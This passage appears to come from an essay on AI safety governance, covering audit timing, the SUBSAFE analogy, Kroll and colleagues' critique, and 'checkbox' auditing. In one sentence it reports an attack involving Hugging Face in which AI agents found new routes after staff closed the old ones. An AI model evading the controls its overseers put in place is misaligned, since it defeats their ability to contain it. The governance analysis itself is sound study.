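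AI products change within months, so a developer could replace a model before a level 2 audit of it is finished. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, major releases as they happen, and software settings continuously and automatically. Findings about who can stop a test should therefore stay accurate longer than findings about a particular model.

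Defenders of the analogy can reply that industries also started safety programs before they fully understood what caused accidents. The Navy created SUBSAFE without knowing exactly why *Thresher* had sunk, and the program worked. Incomplete understanding is therefore a poor reason to postpone recording what was done, dividing authority or investigating near misses. But industries mostly learned from accidents that left them able to try again, so this reply is less reassuring if the first major AI accident could be much worse than an explosion at one plant.

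Kroll and colleagues would object to that last concern. They argue that AI is not too novel for ordinary safety science to assess. They also reject questions about risk "from AI", as if AI were a disaster in itself, because they think such questions distract from harm that arises in actual organisations. One of their examples is a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate medical need. Its developers were worried about bias, but the model underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less money had been spent.

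The Hugging Face attack partly supports Kroll and colleagues, since unheeded alerts and a shared package store contributed to it. It also makes their dismissal of hazards from AI itself harder to accept, because the agents found new routes after staff had closed the old ones. A company can prepare for such hazards without neglecting biased software, and most of the organisational remedies they recommend apply to both.

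They are more critical of "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", in which they include audits and documentation that focus on models with no account of how these make anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues also fear that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Any of these remedies could become a formality. A developer could draw an STPA map and never act on it, or give staff a power to stop work that nobody dares use. A board could look for early signs of this by asking what the company had learned from each practice in the past year and what it had changed as a result.
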